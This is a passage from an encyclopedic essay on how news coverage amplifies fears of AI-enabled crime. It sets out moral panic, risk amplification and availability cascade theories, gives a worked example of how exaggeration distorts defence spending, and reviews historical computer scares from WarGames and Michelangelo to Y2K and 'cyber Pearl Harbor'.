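# Media amplification of AI misuse threats and its effect on risk priorities

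## How news coverage turns a threat into a priority

Media amplification of AI misuse threats is the process by which news reports, and the experts, companies and officials quoted in them, raise concern about criminal uses of artificial intelligence. Those uses range from deepfakes (synthetic images, audio or video of real people) to hacking that an AI system carries out largely by itself. Few people experience such crimes directly. Most voters, company directors and legislators learn about them from the news, and rely partly on that coverage to decide what to worry about, fund or ban.

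In the summer of 2023, news sites ran headlines about WormGPT, a chatbot whose seller marketed it to criminals as lacking the training and filters that make ordinary models refuse harmful requests. Readers could not tell from the headlines whether WormGPT gave criminals a dangerous new ability or the coverage was just free advertising for the seller. The difference matters because a bank that buys protection against criminal chatbots has less to spend on repairing old software. But alarm may also push the bank to finally make those repairs. Because alarm can mislead people about a threat and still leave them better defended, its effects on beliefs and on defenses should be judged separately. Social scientists had studied this kind of alarm for decades before chatbots existed, and their ideas explain different parts of how coverage turns a threat into a priority.

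### Moral panic and the trouble with "disproportionate"

A moral panic is a burst of public alarm that exaggerates the threat a person, group or thing poses to society. The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the idea famous in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of clashes between two British youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers, at seaside resorts in the 1960s. According to Simply Psychology's reference article *Moral Panic*, Cohen analysed press, radio and television coverage, visited the resorts during the disturbances, and interviewed participants, residents, officials and police. He found cold weather, bored teenagers, some scuffling and a few broken windows. The press had exaggerated the numbers and the violence, and had predicted worse to come. The coverage helped make these predictions come true by turning two loose groups into enemies and drawing more young people to the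 resorts in the expectation of trouble.

That feedback is the part of Cohen's account that people most often forget. It applies directly to crime reporting, where coverage can change the thing it describes. A story that reveals a tool's existence, name and power may lead some would-be criminals to buy it.

The sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda later turned Cohen's narrative into five marks of a moral panic, which *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) restates. Concern about the topic rises. Hostility grows towards whoever or whatever people blame for it. People come to agree, to some degree, on the nature of the threat. The public sees the threat as larger than it is, which is called disproportion. Finally, the episode is volatile, meaning that it starts suddenly and does not last.

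The list is less useful for telling exaggerated threats from real ones when the subject is crime. Nobody defends extortion gangs, so almost any story about them produces hostility and consensus, whether it is accurate or absurd. Concern should also rise if the danger is real, and volatility reflects the news cycle more than the danger. The judgment therefore depends almost entirely on disproportion, the gap between how large, near or widespread people say a threat is and what the evidence supports.

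*Moral panics in social media times* (Aguerri, Gatti and Jiménez, 2025) calls proportionality one of the most criticised parts of moral panic theory and names Waddington (1986) and Ungar (2001) among the critics. To call a reaction disproportionate, an analyst must know the size of the threat independently of the reaction. Otherwise, "moral panic" means only that the analyst is less worried than the public. Cohen's own study is open to this criticism because it rests on a single historical case, and Simply Psychology concedes that the study's verdict of overreaction depends on interpretation rather than measurement.

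Defenders of the moral panic concept reply that surveys, crime registers and censuses, though imperfect, still allow the scale of a problem to be compared with the scale of the response on criteria that are not arbitrary. Aguerri and colleagues accept that these sources are products of the society that compiles them. Defenders also narrow the comparison to one between the media's images and rhetoric and reality, including victims' own accounts. Finding a panic in the coverage of some abuse therefore does not mean denying that it has victims. Cohen later spoke, provocatively, of "good" moral panics, which break through public denial of real suffering.

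News coverage of fraud can be compared with police records and insurance payouts, which capture some of the cases. In the first weeks after a new criminal tool appears, there are usually no such figures, so calling the coverage "panic" or "justified alarm" is a guess about what the figures will show.

Heavy coverage of a new technology does not always produce alarm. Dubèl and colleagues looked for signs of a panic over ChatGPT in 2,056 articles that eleven Dutch news outlets published between January and October 2023. They used a language model to score whether each sentence about ChatGPT was positive, neutral or negative, and linked the results to repeated surveys of the Dutch public. People learned of ChatGPT quickly, but neither the news nor the respondents showed a clear sign of panic, and exposure to the news did not in the end affect how people judged ChatGPT's impact on society. The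 study covers one country, ten months and a product in general use, with no special attention to crime. Because it surveyed the general public, a scare confined to the people who set priorities, such as bank security chiefs, ministers or the staff of an AI laboratory, would barely register in its results.

### Why the same panic keeps coming back

Moral panic theory describes one outbreak at a time, but the psychologist Amy Orben wanted to know why nearly the same outbreak follows each new medium. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with the American paediatrician Mary Preston, who in 1941 studied hundreds of children and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Many parents today would be glad if their children listened to radio drama. The worry has since moved to television, then video games, then smartphones, each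 time in the same language of addiction.

Orben divides the cycle into four stages:

1. **Panic creation.** A technology spreads, and people link it to some social change that already troubles them. Behind this lies technological determinism, the belief that technology drives society and that society can do little to steer it.
2. **Political outsourcing.** Politicians gain from being seen to confront the danger, and they hand the search for answers to scientists.
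3. **Wheel reinvention.** Researchers treat the new technology as unlike anything before it. With no shared theory to build on, they ask the questions their predecessors asked about the last one.
4. **No progress, new panic.** The evidence comes too slowly to guide policy. A newer technology arrives and takes the public's attention, the politicians' and the researchers'.

In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for maladjustment in children, and his work helped to bring in restrictions. Adolescent aggression remained a problem, and later critics blamed it on video games. Computers have prompted similar scares, including the one over "cyberporn" in 1995.

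Moral panic theory can explain why editors and bishops raise the alarm, but it does little to explain why research funded in response to one panic is of so little use in the next. Orben adds an account of how institutions fail to learn. The cycle Orben describes also explains why good evidence tends to arrive after the decision it should have informed.

Orben does not conclude that governments should wait for the evidence, and cites David Collingridge's 1980 work on the control of technology. Collingridge argued that by the time a technology's harms are plain, society has built so much around it that control is slow and expensive. Decisions about new technology may therefore have to be gambles, so early action on thin evidence is not by itself a sign of panic.

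Orben's cases are mostly about children and leisure, and crime differs from them in three ways. Fraudsters adapt to bank controls, whereas a radio serial does not adapt to parental controls, so evidence about crime goes out of date faster. But stolen money leaves records, which a child's nervousness does not. Finally, the first published account of a new form of cybercrime often comes from a security vendor, a company that sells protection against cyberattack. Orben's psychologists stood to gain funding and prestige from a panic, whereas a vendor may be selling a product that addresses the threat it has discovered.

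### Amplification, and its opposite

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) sets out a framework that also covers threats nobody panics over, which the two theories discussed so far largely leave out. It borrows from communications theory the idea of a signal passing through a chain of transmitters, each of which strengthens some parts, weakens others and sends on a new version. In this framework the signals concern a risk, and the transmitters, or "stations", include the scientist who assesses it, the agency that manages it, the news media, campaign groups and circles of friends. Every station filters the signals it receives, interprets them and attaches values to them.

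Four properties of the information about a threat affect how much public concern grows. The first is volume, which matters whether or not the information is accurate. The second is dispute, because disagreement among experts leaves the public unsure whether anyone understands the hazard. The third is dramatic presentation, which makes an event memorable, and the fourth is symbolism, which adds associations, as the mushroom cloud does for nuclear power. Concern also depends on the event's "signal value", which is what people think it implies about the future. A train wreck may kill many people but cause little lasting disturbance because trains are familiar, while a small accident in an unfamiliar system suggests that worse is coming. The first crime committed with a new kind of AI therefore has high signal value almost by definition, even if little is stolen.

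The effects then spread outward. Kasperson and colleagues describe a Swiss recall of 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese. Rival French producers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, then fell by more than a quarter.

The framework also explains why some serious risks receive little attention, which the others do not. Indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt were well-documented causes of death but drew little public interest, a pattern called attenuation. Amplification and attenuation can occur together. In 1984, amid intense public concern about contaminated food and groundwater, the US Environmental Protection Agency concentrated its assessment of the fumigant ethylene dibromide on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source. Public concern had affected the assessment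 before any journalist read it, and the public then heard about cancer risks from food and water but nothing about the air.

This filtering is related to a simpler idea from media research called agenda-setting, which is the influence of news on which issues people think about, as distinct from what they conclude. Even the most straightforward technology reporting helps to guide public attention and set agendas, according to an essay in the Columbia Journalism Review. Repeated stories about one risk draw attention away from others, and Kasperson and colleagues cite research in which people's estimates of the main causes of death were related to how much coverage each cause received. Agenda-setting doesn't require false reporting, so checking individual articles won't reveal the mistaken priorities it can produce. For example, a hundred accurate articles about AI-written malicious software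 can convince a company's board that this is its main problem when thieves are getting in with stolen passwords.

Under the framework, there is no "true" risk separate from a socially distorted one, because the social response is part of the risk. This makes it awkward to describe coverage as exaggerated. The framework's chief example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor. The radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident devastated the company that ran the plant and brought stricter regulation and greater public opposition to the whole industry. An essay from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research body, points out that this makes the word "amplified" ambiguous, since it could mean either that the coverage overstates the danger or that the danger itself has grown.

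A false report of an AI attack can cause real harm, and it helps to count that harm separately from the harm done by actual attacks. Suppose a false rumour that an AI had emptied a bank's accounts set off a run on the bank. Any full assessment of the episode would have to include the losses from the run, but the public's alarm would not change the number of attacks that had taken place.

### Cascades and the people who start them

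Each station in Kasperson's chain can amplify or weaken a risk signal, but the framework does little to explain why so many stations would change it in the same direction at once. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein offer an explanation based on the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people judge an event likely if examples come easily to mind. An availability cascade occurs when this shortcut becomes collective. Somebody voices a fear, which makes it easier to recall, so more people find it plausible and voice it in turn.

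Two motives drive the process. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a danger adopt what others seem to believe, which is rational because the others may know more. In a reputational cascade, people go along to win approval or avoid censure, whatever they privately think. A company's head of security has reason to do both. He cannot investigate every new criminal tool, so he relies on what his peers seem to believe. His career suffers if he dismisses a threat that materialises, whereas hardly anyone will notice if he buys unnecessary protection.

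Agreement among sources is weaker evidence than it looks, because twenty articles, a minister's speech and a conference panel may all come from one press release. Kuran and Sunstein mention journalism students at the University of Tennessee who sent newspapers a fake press release from an invented pressure group. Most newspapers ignored it, but many ran the story without checking it, and one added made-up details.

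Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who deliberately start cascades. In a common method they describe, a group gives carefully chosen information to selected journalists, who rush out stories that justify the group's work. Their example is the yearly reports that suicides rise around Christmas. The suicide rate between Thanksgiving and New Year was not unusually high, and in some years it was slightly below normal. Reporters got the idea from crisis hotlines, which found it easiest to raise money in December.

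The hotlines resemble a security vendor with a new report, but Kuran and Sunstein do not accuse them of cynicism. The hotlines' staff had honourable aims, and the money raised may well have saved more lives than were lost through the misleading publicity. Most availability entrepreneurs more or less believe their own warnings, since they rely on the same heuristic as everyone else and spend their days among people who share the fear. Threat inflation, which means presenting a threat as greater than the evidence warrants, does not require lying. It can even do good by overcoming apathy about a long-neglected problem.

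### Criti-hype

The theories so far could also apply to a food scare, but the last one is specific to technology because it concerns fears based on marketing claims. In 2021, Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that, in the paraphrase of *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), "both needs and feeds on hype". The critic accepts the maker's claims about what the product can do but treats those abilities as frightening instead of wonderful.

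*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that cannot do what its sellers promise, shows how fear of an overstated capability can damage policy. Its example is emotion recognition, software that supposedly reads feelings from faces. US Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use it to identify dissidents in public places with great accuracy. A rule based on that worry would endorse the manufacturers' central claim, that the software can assess emotions, and so might speed its adoption in places the rule does not cover. There, faulty systems would harm the people they misjudged. In the paper's terms, "wishful worries" about a mythical product draw attention away from the "actual agonies" that the real one causes.

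The incentive to exaggerate is even stronger with criminal chatbots, which are language models, or repackaged versions of them, sold as free of safeguards and fit for crime. Sellers want buyers to think the product is powerful. Vendors selling defences and editors writing headlines also want it to seem powerful. Disappointed customers are best placed to contradict them, but they are unlikely to contact a newspaper because they are criminals.

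### Testing the coverage for accuracy

These ideas explain how alarm grows. Judging a particular alarm also requires testing whether it was accurate and, separately, whether it did any good.

Coverage fails the accuracy test if it was wrong about the threat's size, timing or kind. Size means the number of attacks, the losses and, above all, the uplift, which is the extra ability an AI tool gives a criminal beyond what other means already provided. If a gang uses a chatbot to write scam emails it would otherwise have copied from a template, the crime is real but the uplift is close to zero.

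Most errors of timing come from coverage of proofs of concept, which are working demonstrations that an attack is possible, not evidence that anyone has used it. A report that implies criminals have already adopted the attack is early, perhaps by years. This is a less serious error than inventing a threat, because defences take time to build and an early warning may be the most useful kind. But a security product bought in the first year may be obsolete if the attack doesn't come until the fifth.

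Criti-hype, criticism that repeats exaggerated claims about a technology, tends to mislead people about the kind of threat they face. The public hears about AI that can carry out break-ins on its own, while criminals use the same model to translate scam letters to lonely pensioners. A defender who believes the coverage spends money on network monitoring when scammers are reaching their victims by phone.

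Whether a predicted attack happened does not settle whether the coverage was reasonable on the evidence available at the time. A year without an attack does not refute a warning that one had a one-in-ten chance of happening, and a lucky guess is not good reporting just because it came true. The easiest failure to establish is a report that stated something as fact when nobody had evidence for it at the time.

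### Testing what the alarm bought

The value test asks what people did because of the alarm, and whether it was worth the price. In its simplest form, a defence is worth buying when

chance of attack × loss if it succeeds × share of that loss averted > cost of the defence.

A hypothetical example shows how news coverage can distort a firm's priorities. Suppose a firm faces a 2% chance in the coming year of an AI-run attack that would cost it $50 million. For $1 million, it can buy a product that works only against such attacks and would avert 60% of the loss. The product is worth 0.02 × $50 million × 0.6, or $0.6 million, so the firm should not buy it. Now suppose the news has persuaded the directors that the chance is 20%. The product then seems to be worth $6 million, and they buy it. Because the break-even chance is about 3.3%, they would have made the same mistake if the coverage had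 only doubled their estimate to 4%.

That product is a threat-specific defence, which pays off only if a particular threat is real. General defence, such as fixing software flaws promptly and using strong login checks, works against many threats. Suppose the firm spends its $1 million on general defence instead, and this also averts 60% of the loss from the AI-run attack. It would avert 60% of the loss from a conventional attack too, which has a 10% chance of happening and would cost another $50 million. The protection against the conventional attack is worth 0.10 × $50 million × 0.6, or $3 million. Adding the $0.6 million from the AI threat brings the total to $3.6 million at the true figure.

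| What $1 million buys (invented figures) | Value if the chance of an AI-run attack is 2% | Value if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| AI-specific product, averts 60% of the AI loss | $0.6 million | $6 million |
| AI-specific product, averts 95% of the AI loss | $0.95 million | $9.5 million |
| General defence, averts 60% of both losses | $3.6 million | $9 million |

Directors who are frightened into buying the general defence have acted on a false belief, but they have still made a good purchase. It would have been worth $3 million even if the AI threat had not existed. The defence had been worth buying for years, and the scare prompted them to buy it. Kuran and Sunstein had this benefit in mind when they wrote of overcoming public torpor.

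The middle row shows the opposite danger. A better AI-specific product that averts 95% of the loss is not quite worth its price at the true figure of 2%, but at the reported 20% it appears to beat the general defence. Directors who believed the news and had only $1 million to spend would choose it, giving up $3.6 million of real protection for $0.95 million. Exaggeration does the most damage when it decides between two purchases. The firm's accounts would not show the resulting loss, because they don't record the value of a defence it did not buy.

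The test is harder to apply to real events than the arithmetic suggests. Alarm should be credited only with actions people would not have taken anyway, and firms that announce new spending after a scare may have planned it long before. Coverage can also change the first term in the formula if it draws newcomers to a crime, as happened at the seaside resorts Cohen studied. The cost of laws and of safeguards in AI models includes the legitimate work they prevent, and a rule made in a hurry may stay in force after the fear that prompted it has passed.

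Another objection is that the formula treats a small chance of a huge loss as equal to a large chance of a modest one whenever probability times loss comes out the same. Kasperson and colleagues point out that most people do not see risk that way, and they often have good reason not to. A firm that a $50 million loss would bankrupt may sensibly pay more than the expected loss to avoid it, as householders do when they insure against fire. If a bank's collapse would bring down others, its regulator has grounds to require it to do the same. A defence against such threats may therefore be worth having even if it costs more than the expected loss it prevents, provided someone can show that the catastrophe is possible and that the defence would stop it.

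## Computer scares before generative AI, 1983 to 2014

Warnings of computer catastrophe are much older than chatbots used for crime. The older warnings are easier to judge because, in most cases, the figures needed to check whether the coverage was accurate and what the warnings achieved are now available.

### WarGames and the first American laws

In *WarGames*, which opened in American cinemas on 3 June 1983, a teenager breaks into the computer of NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Ronald Reagan watched the film the next night. Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, describes how Reagan put down his notes at a meeting on arms talks the following week and described the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of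 Staff, whether this could really happen. A week later Vessey told him the problem was "much worse than you think".

Vessey could answer quickly because a few specialists had worried about this for years. Willis Ware, who headed computer science at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had warned in 1967 that once people could reach a computer from unprotected places, a skilled outsider could get in and take secret files. The film's writers had asked Ware whether the military would really leave such a computer open to the public telephone network, and he told them that some officers did so to work from home. Officials had played down the risk for 16 years before the film amplified concern about it.

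The film was right that outsiders could get in, but the directive that grew out of Reagan's question was mainly about foreign intelligence services. NSDD-145, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (September 1984), also lists terrorists and criminals as possible threats but doesn't mention teenagers. It made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, "national manager" for the security of sensitive government systems. Kaplan writes that this put the agency in charge of business and personal computers too, but the directive only called for the government to encourage, advise and sometimes assist private firms. It also gave the NSA no right to inspect another department without that department's approval.

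Even so, Representative Jack Brooks of Texas objected to a secret directive giving this role to an agency barred from spying on Americans, and he sponsored a law to override it. That law, the Computer Security Act of 1987, left the NSA in control of military computers only, according to *Nervous System*, a history of the episode by the consultancy BRG. *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), testimony on the bill by GAO, Congress's audit office, lists its provisions as security standards, research, training and a security plan from every operator of a sensitive federal system. These are all general defensive measures. It is uncertain how much the film contributed to them, since NSDD-145 replaced an earlier presidential policy and told agencies to continue work already under way. The film probably sped up that work and drew the president's attention to it.

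The crime laws, by contrast, came out of real break-ins by teenagers. Young hobbyists, including a Milwaukee group called the 414s, had entered computers at several well-known institutions, among them the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. The laboratory's summary, *Attacks on computers*, covers several days of congressional hearings on such groups and six House bills from a single session.

The US Office of Technology Assessment (1986), which advised Congress, thought that lawmakers were focusing on the wrong threat. Its report *Computer Crime* judged that the significance of teenage hackers "has been overblown". Many incidents, on close examination, had caused little damage or involved break-ins that better passwords would have stopped. Some damage estimates included the cost of security that the owner should have installed beforehand. Almost all experts agreed that dishonest employees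 were the far greater danger. In the Equity Funding fraud, the best-known case of the 1970s, insiders used a computer to generate $2.1 billion of fictitious insurance policies.

Senator Abraham Ribicoff introduced a computer-crime bill in 1977, but it stalled partly because colleagues thought it stretched federal power too far. The Office of Technology Assessment attributes some of Congress's later motivation to act to publicity about hackers. The law Congress passed in 1984 focused on trespass, making unauthorised access to classified information a felony and unauthorised access to bank or federal government data a misdemeanour. In the final negotiations, legislators dropped a clause aimed at people who broke in to commit fraud. Congress widened the law with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which is still the main federal statute against hacking. Arguments over what counts as exceeding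 authorised access lasted until 2021, when the Supreme Court narrowed the phrase's meaning in *Van Buren v. United States*.

People alarmed about hackers thus misjudged the kind of threat. A federal law against breaking into computers was still worth having, but it did little about the threat from employees.

### Michelangelo, 1992

The Michelangelo virus spread between PCs on floppy disks and did nothing noticeable until 6 March, the artist's birthday. If somebody started an infected machine that day, the virus destroyed data on its hard disk. It first turned up in New Zealand in 1991 and became news in January 1992, when a computer maker found that it had shipped up to 500 infected machines.

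*Michelangelo fiasco* (Rosenberger, 1992), a critic's day-by-day record of the coverage, traces how estimates of the virus's reach grew. On 29 January, a wire story cited hundreds of thousands of computers. On 11 February, Reuters reported a figure of five million worldwide from John McAfee, the head of a leading anti-virus company. On 3 March, a German academic told Reuters that a quarter of American PCs were infected. The next day, another anti-virus executive told the Associated Press that users were more likely to spill coffee on their keyboards than to catch the virus.

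According to Smith's *The Little Virus That Didn't*, McAfee said that the five million figure came from extrapolating a study of 600 sites, and that he had given reporters a range of 50,000 to five million and let them choose. Charles Rutstein, a researcher at a security consultancy, had told reporters to expect no more than 10,000. Many articles omitted or barely mentioned that McAfee's company sold anti-virus software and expected revenue of more than $20 million that year. McAfee denied hyping the threat and said that calls from people who had not paid for his software had cost him money. The *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* gave the story little credence, so a sceptical reading was possible at the time.

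On the day, AT&T lost data on two of its roughly 250,000 PCs. The Associated Press and *USA Today* could trace only a few thousand affected machines worldwide, including 2,400 that an earlier newspaper report had wrongly placed at one college. McAfee revised his estimate to 10,000 by assuming that the victims who telephoned him were 5% of the total.

Some reporters and vendors replied that little happened because the warnings had led millions of people to check their machines. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) provides evidence to test this, using IBM's records of virus incidents on several hundred thousand PCs, mostly in large companies. If Michelangelo had been widespread, the rush of checking before 6 March would have found it on many machines. Instead, people found far more of other viruses, and one called Stoned turned up about three times as often. The IBM researchers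 estimated that ordinary hardware failure would destroy about as many hard disks that day as Michelangelo. IBM sold anti-virus software, so they had no commercial reason to play the virus down.

The anti-virus software people bought was more useful than their beliefs about Michelangelo, because it removed many infections that had nothing to do with that virus. In some places, people queued around the block for it. Rosenberger notes that Microcom gave away a program that removed Michelangelo and detected 668 other viruses, while Symantec's free program looked only for Michelangelo. A frightened customer could easily have taken either the general defence or the threat-specific one.

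White and colleagues describe the fall in infections after March 1992 as temporary. Anti-virus software worked well inside organisations that managed it centrally, but over the following years it made little difference to how common viruses were worldwide. The spread of Microsoft Windows reduced infections more, because many viruses stopped Windows from starting and users had to remove them.

### Cyberporn and the Communications Decency Act

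Three years after forecasters overestimated how many machines the Michelangelo virus would affect, a scare over online pornography rested on research that had counted the wrong thing. On 3 July 1995 *Time* put "Cyberporn" on its cover, with a picture of a shocked child at a keyboard. The story relied on a study in the *Georgetown Law Journal* by Marty Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University. Rimm had surveyed 917,410 sexually explicit images, stories and film clips, and reported that 83.5% of the images on Usenet, a network of online discussion groups, were pornographic.

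Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak of Vanderbilt University published a detailed critique within days. Most of the 917,410 items came from private adult bulletin boards, which charged for access and were not part of the open internet. The 83.5% figure covered only selected Usenet image groups. *Time*'s article reported that pornographic images made up about 3% of Usenet messages, and that Usenet made up 11.5% of internet traffic. Multiplying those figures gives about a third of one per cent of internet traffic. No expert had reviewed the study in the usual way, because law students edit most American law journals. *Time* had also obtained it under an exclusive arrangement that kept most outside experts from reading it before publication. Three weeks later the magazine reported the criticisms.

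The Senate voted 84 to 16 for Senator James Exon's Communications Decency Act on 14 June, before the issue appeared, so the cover could not have prompted that vote. Senator Charles Grassley later cited the study in the Senate, and it gave supporters a figure to cite while the bill went through the rest of Congress. President Bill Clinton signed the act in February 1996. It set a penalty of up to two years in prison for knowingly sending "indecent" material to minors online, or displaying "patently offensive" material where they could see it.

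In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down those provisions. Websites could seldom tell how old a visitor was, so the act would in practice have kept adults from material they had a right to see. The justices also accepted the trial court's finding that users "seldom encounter such content accidentally", and pointed to filtering software as a less restrictive way for parents to protect children. Section 230, a separate part of the act that protects websites from most liability for what their users post, survived and has affected the internet far more than the ban would have.

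### The Year 2000 bug

Programmers from the 1960s onwards stored years as two digits to save memory. A program that took "00" to mean 1900 might miscalculate interest, reject a valid card or stop. Nobody disputes that this fault, usually called Y2K, was real and widespread, but people disagree about how much damage it would have done with less spending on repairs.

Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer consultant, brought the year 2000 computer problem to wide notice with a 1993 article in the trade paper *Computerworld*, headlined "Doomsday 2000". In the late 1990s the economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a worldwide recession at 70%, and television programmes showed families storing food in case the power failed. The research firm Gartner estimated that repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. The US Department of Commerce put American spending at about $100 billion,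 or more than $350 for every resident. Congress passed a law in 1998 that protected companies from some legal risks when they shared information about faults and repairs, and another in 1999 that limited lawsuits over failures. The Federal Reserve printed an extra $50 billion in banknotes in case worried savers emptied the cash machines.

Midnight on 1 January 2000 passed quietly almost everywhere. No country lost its power grid or banking system, but some of the failures that did occur were serious. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for months, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome. An American ground station that processed data from spy satellites broke down for several hours, apparently because of a faulty Y2K repair.

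The US Senate's special committee on the Y2K problem took the lack of serious disruption as proof of success, and called its final report *Y2K Aftermath: Crisis Averted* (2000). People who did the repairs tend to agree. Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who led Y2K work at the consultancy Deloitte, argued in the *Guardian* in 2019 that the threat had been real and that engineers had removed it. The best evidence for this view comes from tests made before the date. When Chrysler moved the clocks forward at one of its car plants, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. Uncaught date errors also caused failures later, as in January 2010, when about 30 million German bank cards malfunctioned because their chips could not handle the new year.

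The economist John Quiggin made the opposing case in *The Y2K Scare* (2005). He argued that if repair had prevented a disaster, those who did little of it should have suffered one. Italy, Russia and South Korea spent far less than the United States, Britain or Australia, and fared about as well. Within the United States, many schools were not ready in the autumn of 1999, and an estimated 1.5 million small businesses had done nothing, yet neither group reported serious trouble. Many programs also handle future dates, and some organisations were already working in their 2000 financial year during 1999, so a good share of the failures should have appeared that year, but few did.

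This argument has force because it tests Western officials' prediction that the laggards would fail. The US State Department allowed non-essential staff to leave its embassies in Russia and three neighbouring countries before New Year. An explanation of why those countries were safe is less convincing when it comes from people who had predicted failures there.

The countries and firms that spent little on Y2K repairs were not a clean comparison group. Russian utilities relied less on computers and had staff who could run them by hand. Late starters could also use repairs that others had paid for. Once Microsoft or a maker of banking software had corrected its product, a customer in Milan got the correction with the next update. A small firm that "did nothing" may have been running a packaged program that its supplier had already repaired. But lower dependence on computers does not explain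 much about Italy or South Korea, which were rich and heavily computerised.

These arguments are partly about different parts of the spending. Large banks, insurers and government departments ran old custom-written programs that no supplier was going to fix. The case for repairing those in advance is strong, and the experience of schools and small shops has little bearing on it. Quiggin's evidence is more relevant to the rest of the spending, which went on searching for faulty chips in lifts and valves, auditing suppliers, and replacing minor systems that staff could have repaired when they failed. Much of that spending probably achieved very little. Nobody can reliably estimate the split between necessary and unnecessary spending, because no one kept a record of Y2K faults, as IBM did for viruses, that compared repaired systems with unrepaired ones.

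The coverage therefore got the timing exactly right but exaggerated the size of the problem. It also misled people about the kind of failure to expect. Sheffield's wrong test results, which went unnoticed until May, were much more typical of the bug than the falling aircraft in the television specials.

Y2K repair was mostly threat-specific, since correcting a date field does not protect against other threats. But many companies had to make their first complete list of the computers they owned, and they replaced old machines as they did so. *The Surprising Legacy of Y2K* (2005), by the public-radio documentary unit American RadioWorks, reported that backup plans made for Y2K helped New York recover after the attacks of September 2001. These benefits were real but small compared with the $100 billion spent.

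### "Cyber Pearl Harbor"

Unlike the Y2K prediction, which everyone could check on a known date, the warning of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" has no date, so it can never be proved wrong. Winn Schwartau, an American security writer, warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991. Early the next year he told reporters that the Michelangelo virus could spread in a way that viruses usually cannot. When American officials called for a "Manhattan Project" on computer security in the mid-1990s, a former hacker replied in the Los Angeles Times piece *The Scare Stories About Security Miss Real Issues* that hackers cost companies money but should not serve as "boogeymen" for such a programme.

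The best-known version came from Leon Panetta, the US defence secretary, in a speech in October 2012. He warned that attackers could derail trains carrying lethal chemicals, contaminate city water supplies or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. A cybersecurity bill he supported had failed in the Senate that summer, and he used the speech to press for it.

Sean Lawson, a communication scholar at the University of Utah, calls this kind of talk "cyber-doom" rhetoric. In *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2013), he compared its scenarios with what happens when societies lose their infrastructure. Planners between the world wars expected bombing to cause mass panic and rapid surrender, but it did not. Sociologists who study blackouts, earthquakes and hurricanes find that people mostly stay calm and help each other, and that crews improvise repairs. Lawson concluded that the scenarios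 owe more to an old fear that modern society is fragile than to evidence about computers. He also thought they wrongly steered policy towards military control and away from local resilience and repair.

Events have mostly supported Lawson. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but staff restored it within hours by working the switches manually. But his evidence is stronger against predictions of social collapse than against predictions of heavy financial loss, and most of the disasters he cites struck one region while the rest of the country could send help. An attack on many places at once would be a harder test of his argument.

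Like Panetta, American presidents framed cyber issues in ways that encouraged fear and made them a matter of national security. Joshua Hill and Nancy Marion found this in a study of presidential speeches from 1995 to 2015 that used "cyber" terms, which Steinmetz (2018) summarises in *Technocrime at the Margins*, the introduction to a special journal issue.

The policy that followed was milder than Panetta's speech. The bill failed again in November 2012. President Barack Obama then issued an executive order, which led in 2014 to a voluntary framework from the government's standards agency. The framework advises organisations to list their systems, control who has access and plan for recovery. This is sound general defence, regardless of Panetta's comparison to Pearl Harbor.

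### Organised crime goes "cyber"

British newspapers preferred a different comparison, to organised crime. Lavorgna (2018), in *Cyber-organised crime*, searched UK national newspapers from 2010 to 2016 for items of at least 500 words in which "cyber" and "organised" appeared in the same sentence, and judged 213 relevant. She coded passages by who was speaking and how they linked cybercrime to organised crime, and her counts are of these passages, not articles.

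Politicians and other senior policymakers made the link between online crime and organised crime most often, in 49 passages, followed by security companies and consultants in 42 and police and other law enforcement bodies in 21. Five passages openly advertised particular companies. In 134 passages the link was only general, with "organised" used to mean "serious". Thirty-six described the criminals as foreigners attacking Britain from abroad, and only one mentioned British organised crime online.

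Research on the criminals gave this picture little support. In the studies that Lavorgna reviews, online offenders mostly work in loose networks whose members come and go, without the lasting structure of a mafia. She does not deny that some established gangs work online, but she is concerned that the label brings money and powers. Thirteen passages tied the label directly to a demand for new powers or resources, mostly for two bills that critics called the "Snooper's Charter". The first, in 2012, never reached Parliament. The second became the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which requires internet companies to keep records of the connections their customers make.

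Lavorgna found most features of a moral panic but little moral outrage, which appeared in only 21 passages. The speakers were mainly trying to persuade legislators and customers, and the public only had to accept the result. She searched only for items containing both words, so her study cannot show how often cybercrime reporting as a whole paired them. It cannot show that the coverage caused the 2016 act either, which ministers also justified by citing terrorism and child abuse.

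Talk of organised gangs can also distract from simpler remedies. In the journal issue that Steinmetz introduced, the criminologist M. R. McGuire points out that malicious software often gets in because someone clicks on a link out of curiosity, greed or fear. Official British advice still focused on firewalls, filters and other technical products.

### Heartbleed, 2014

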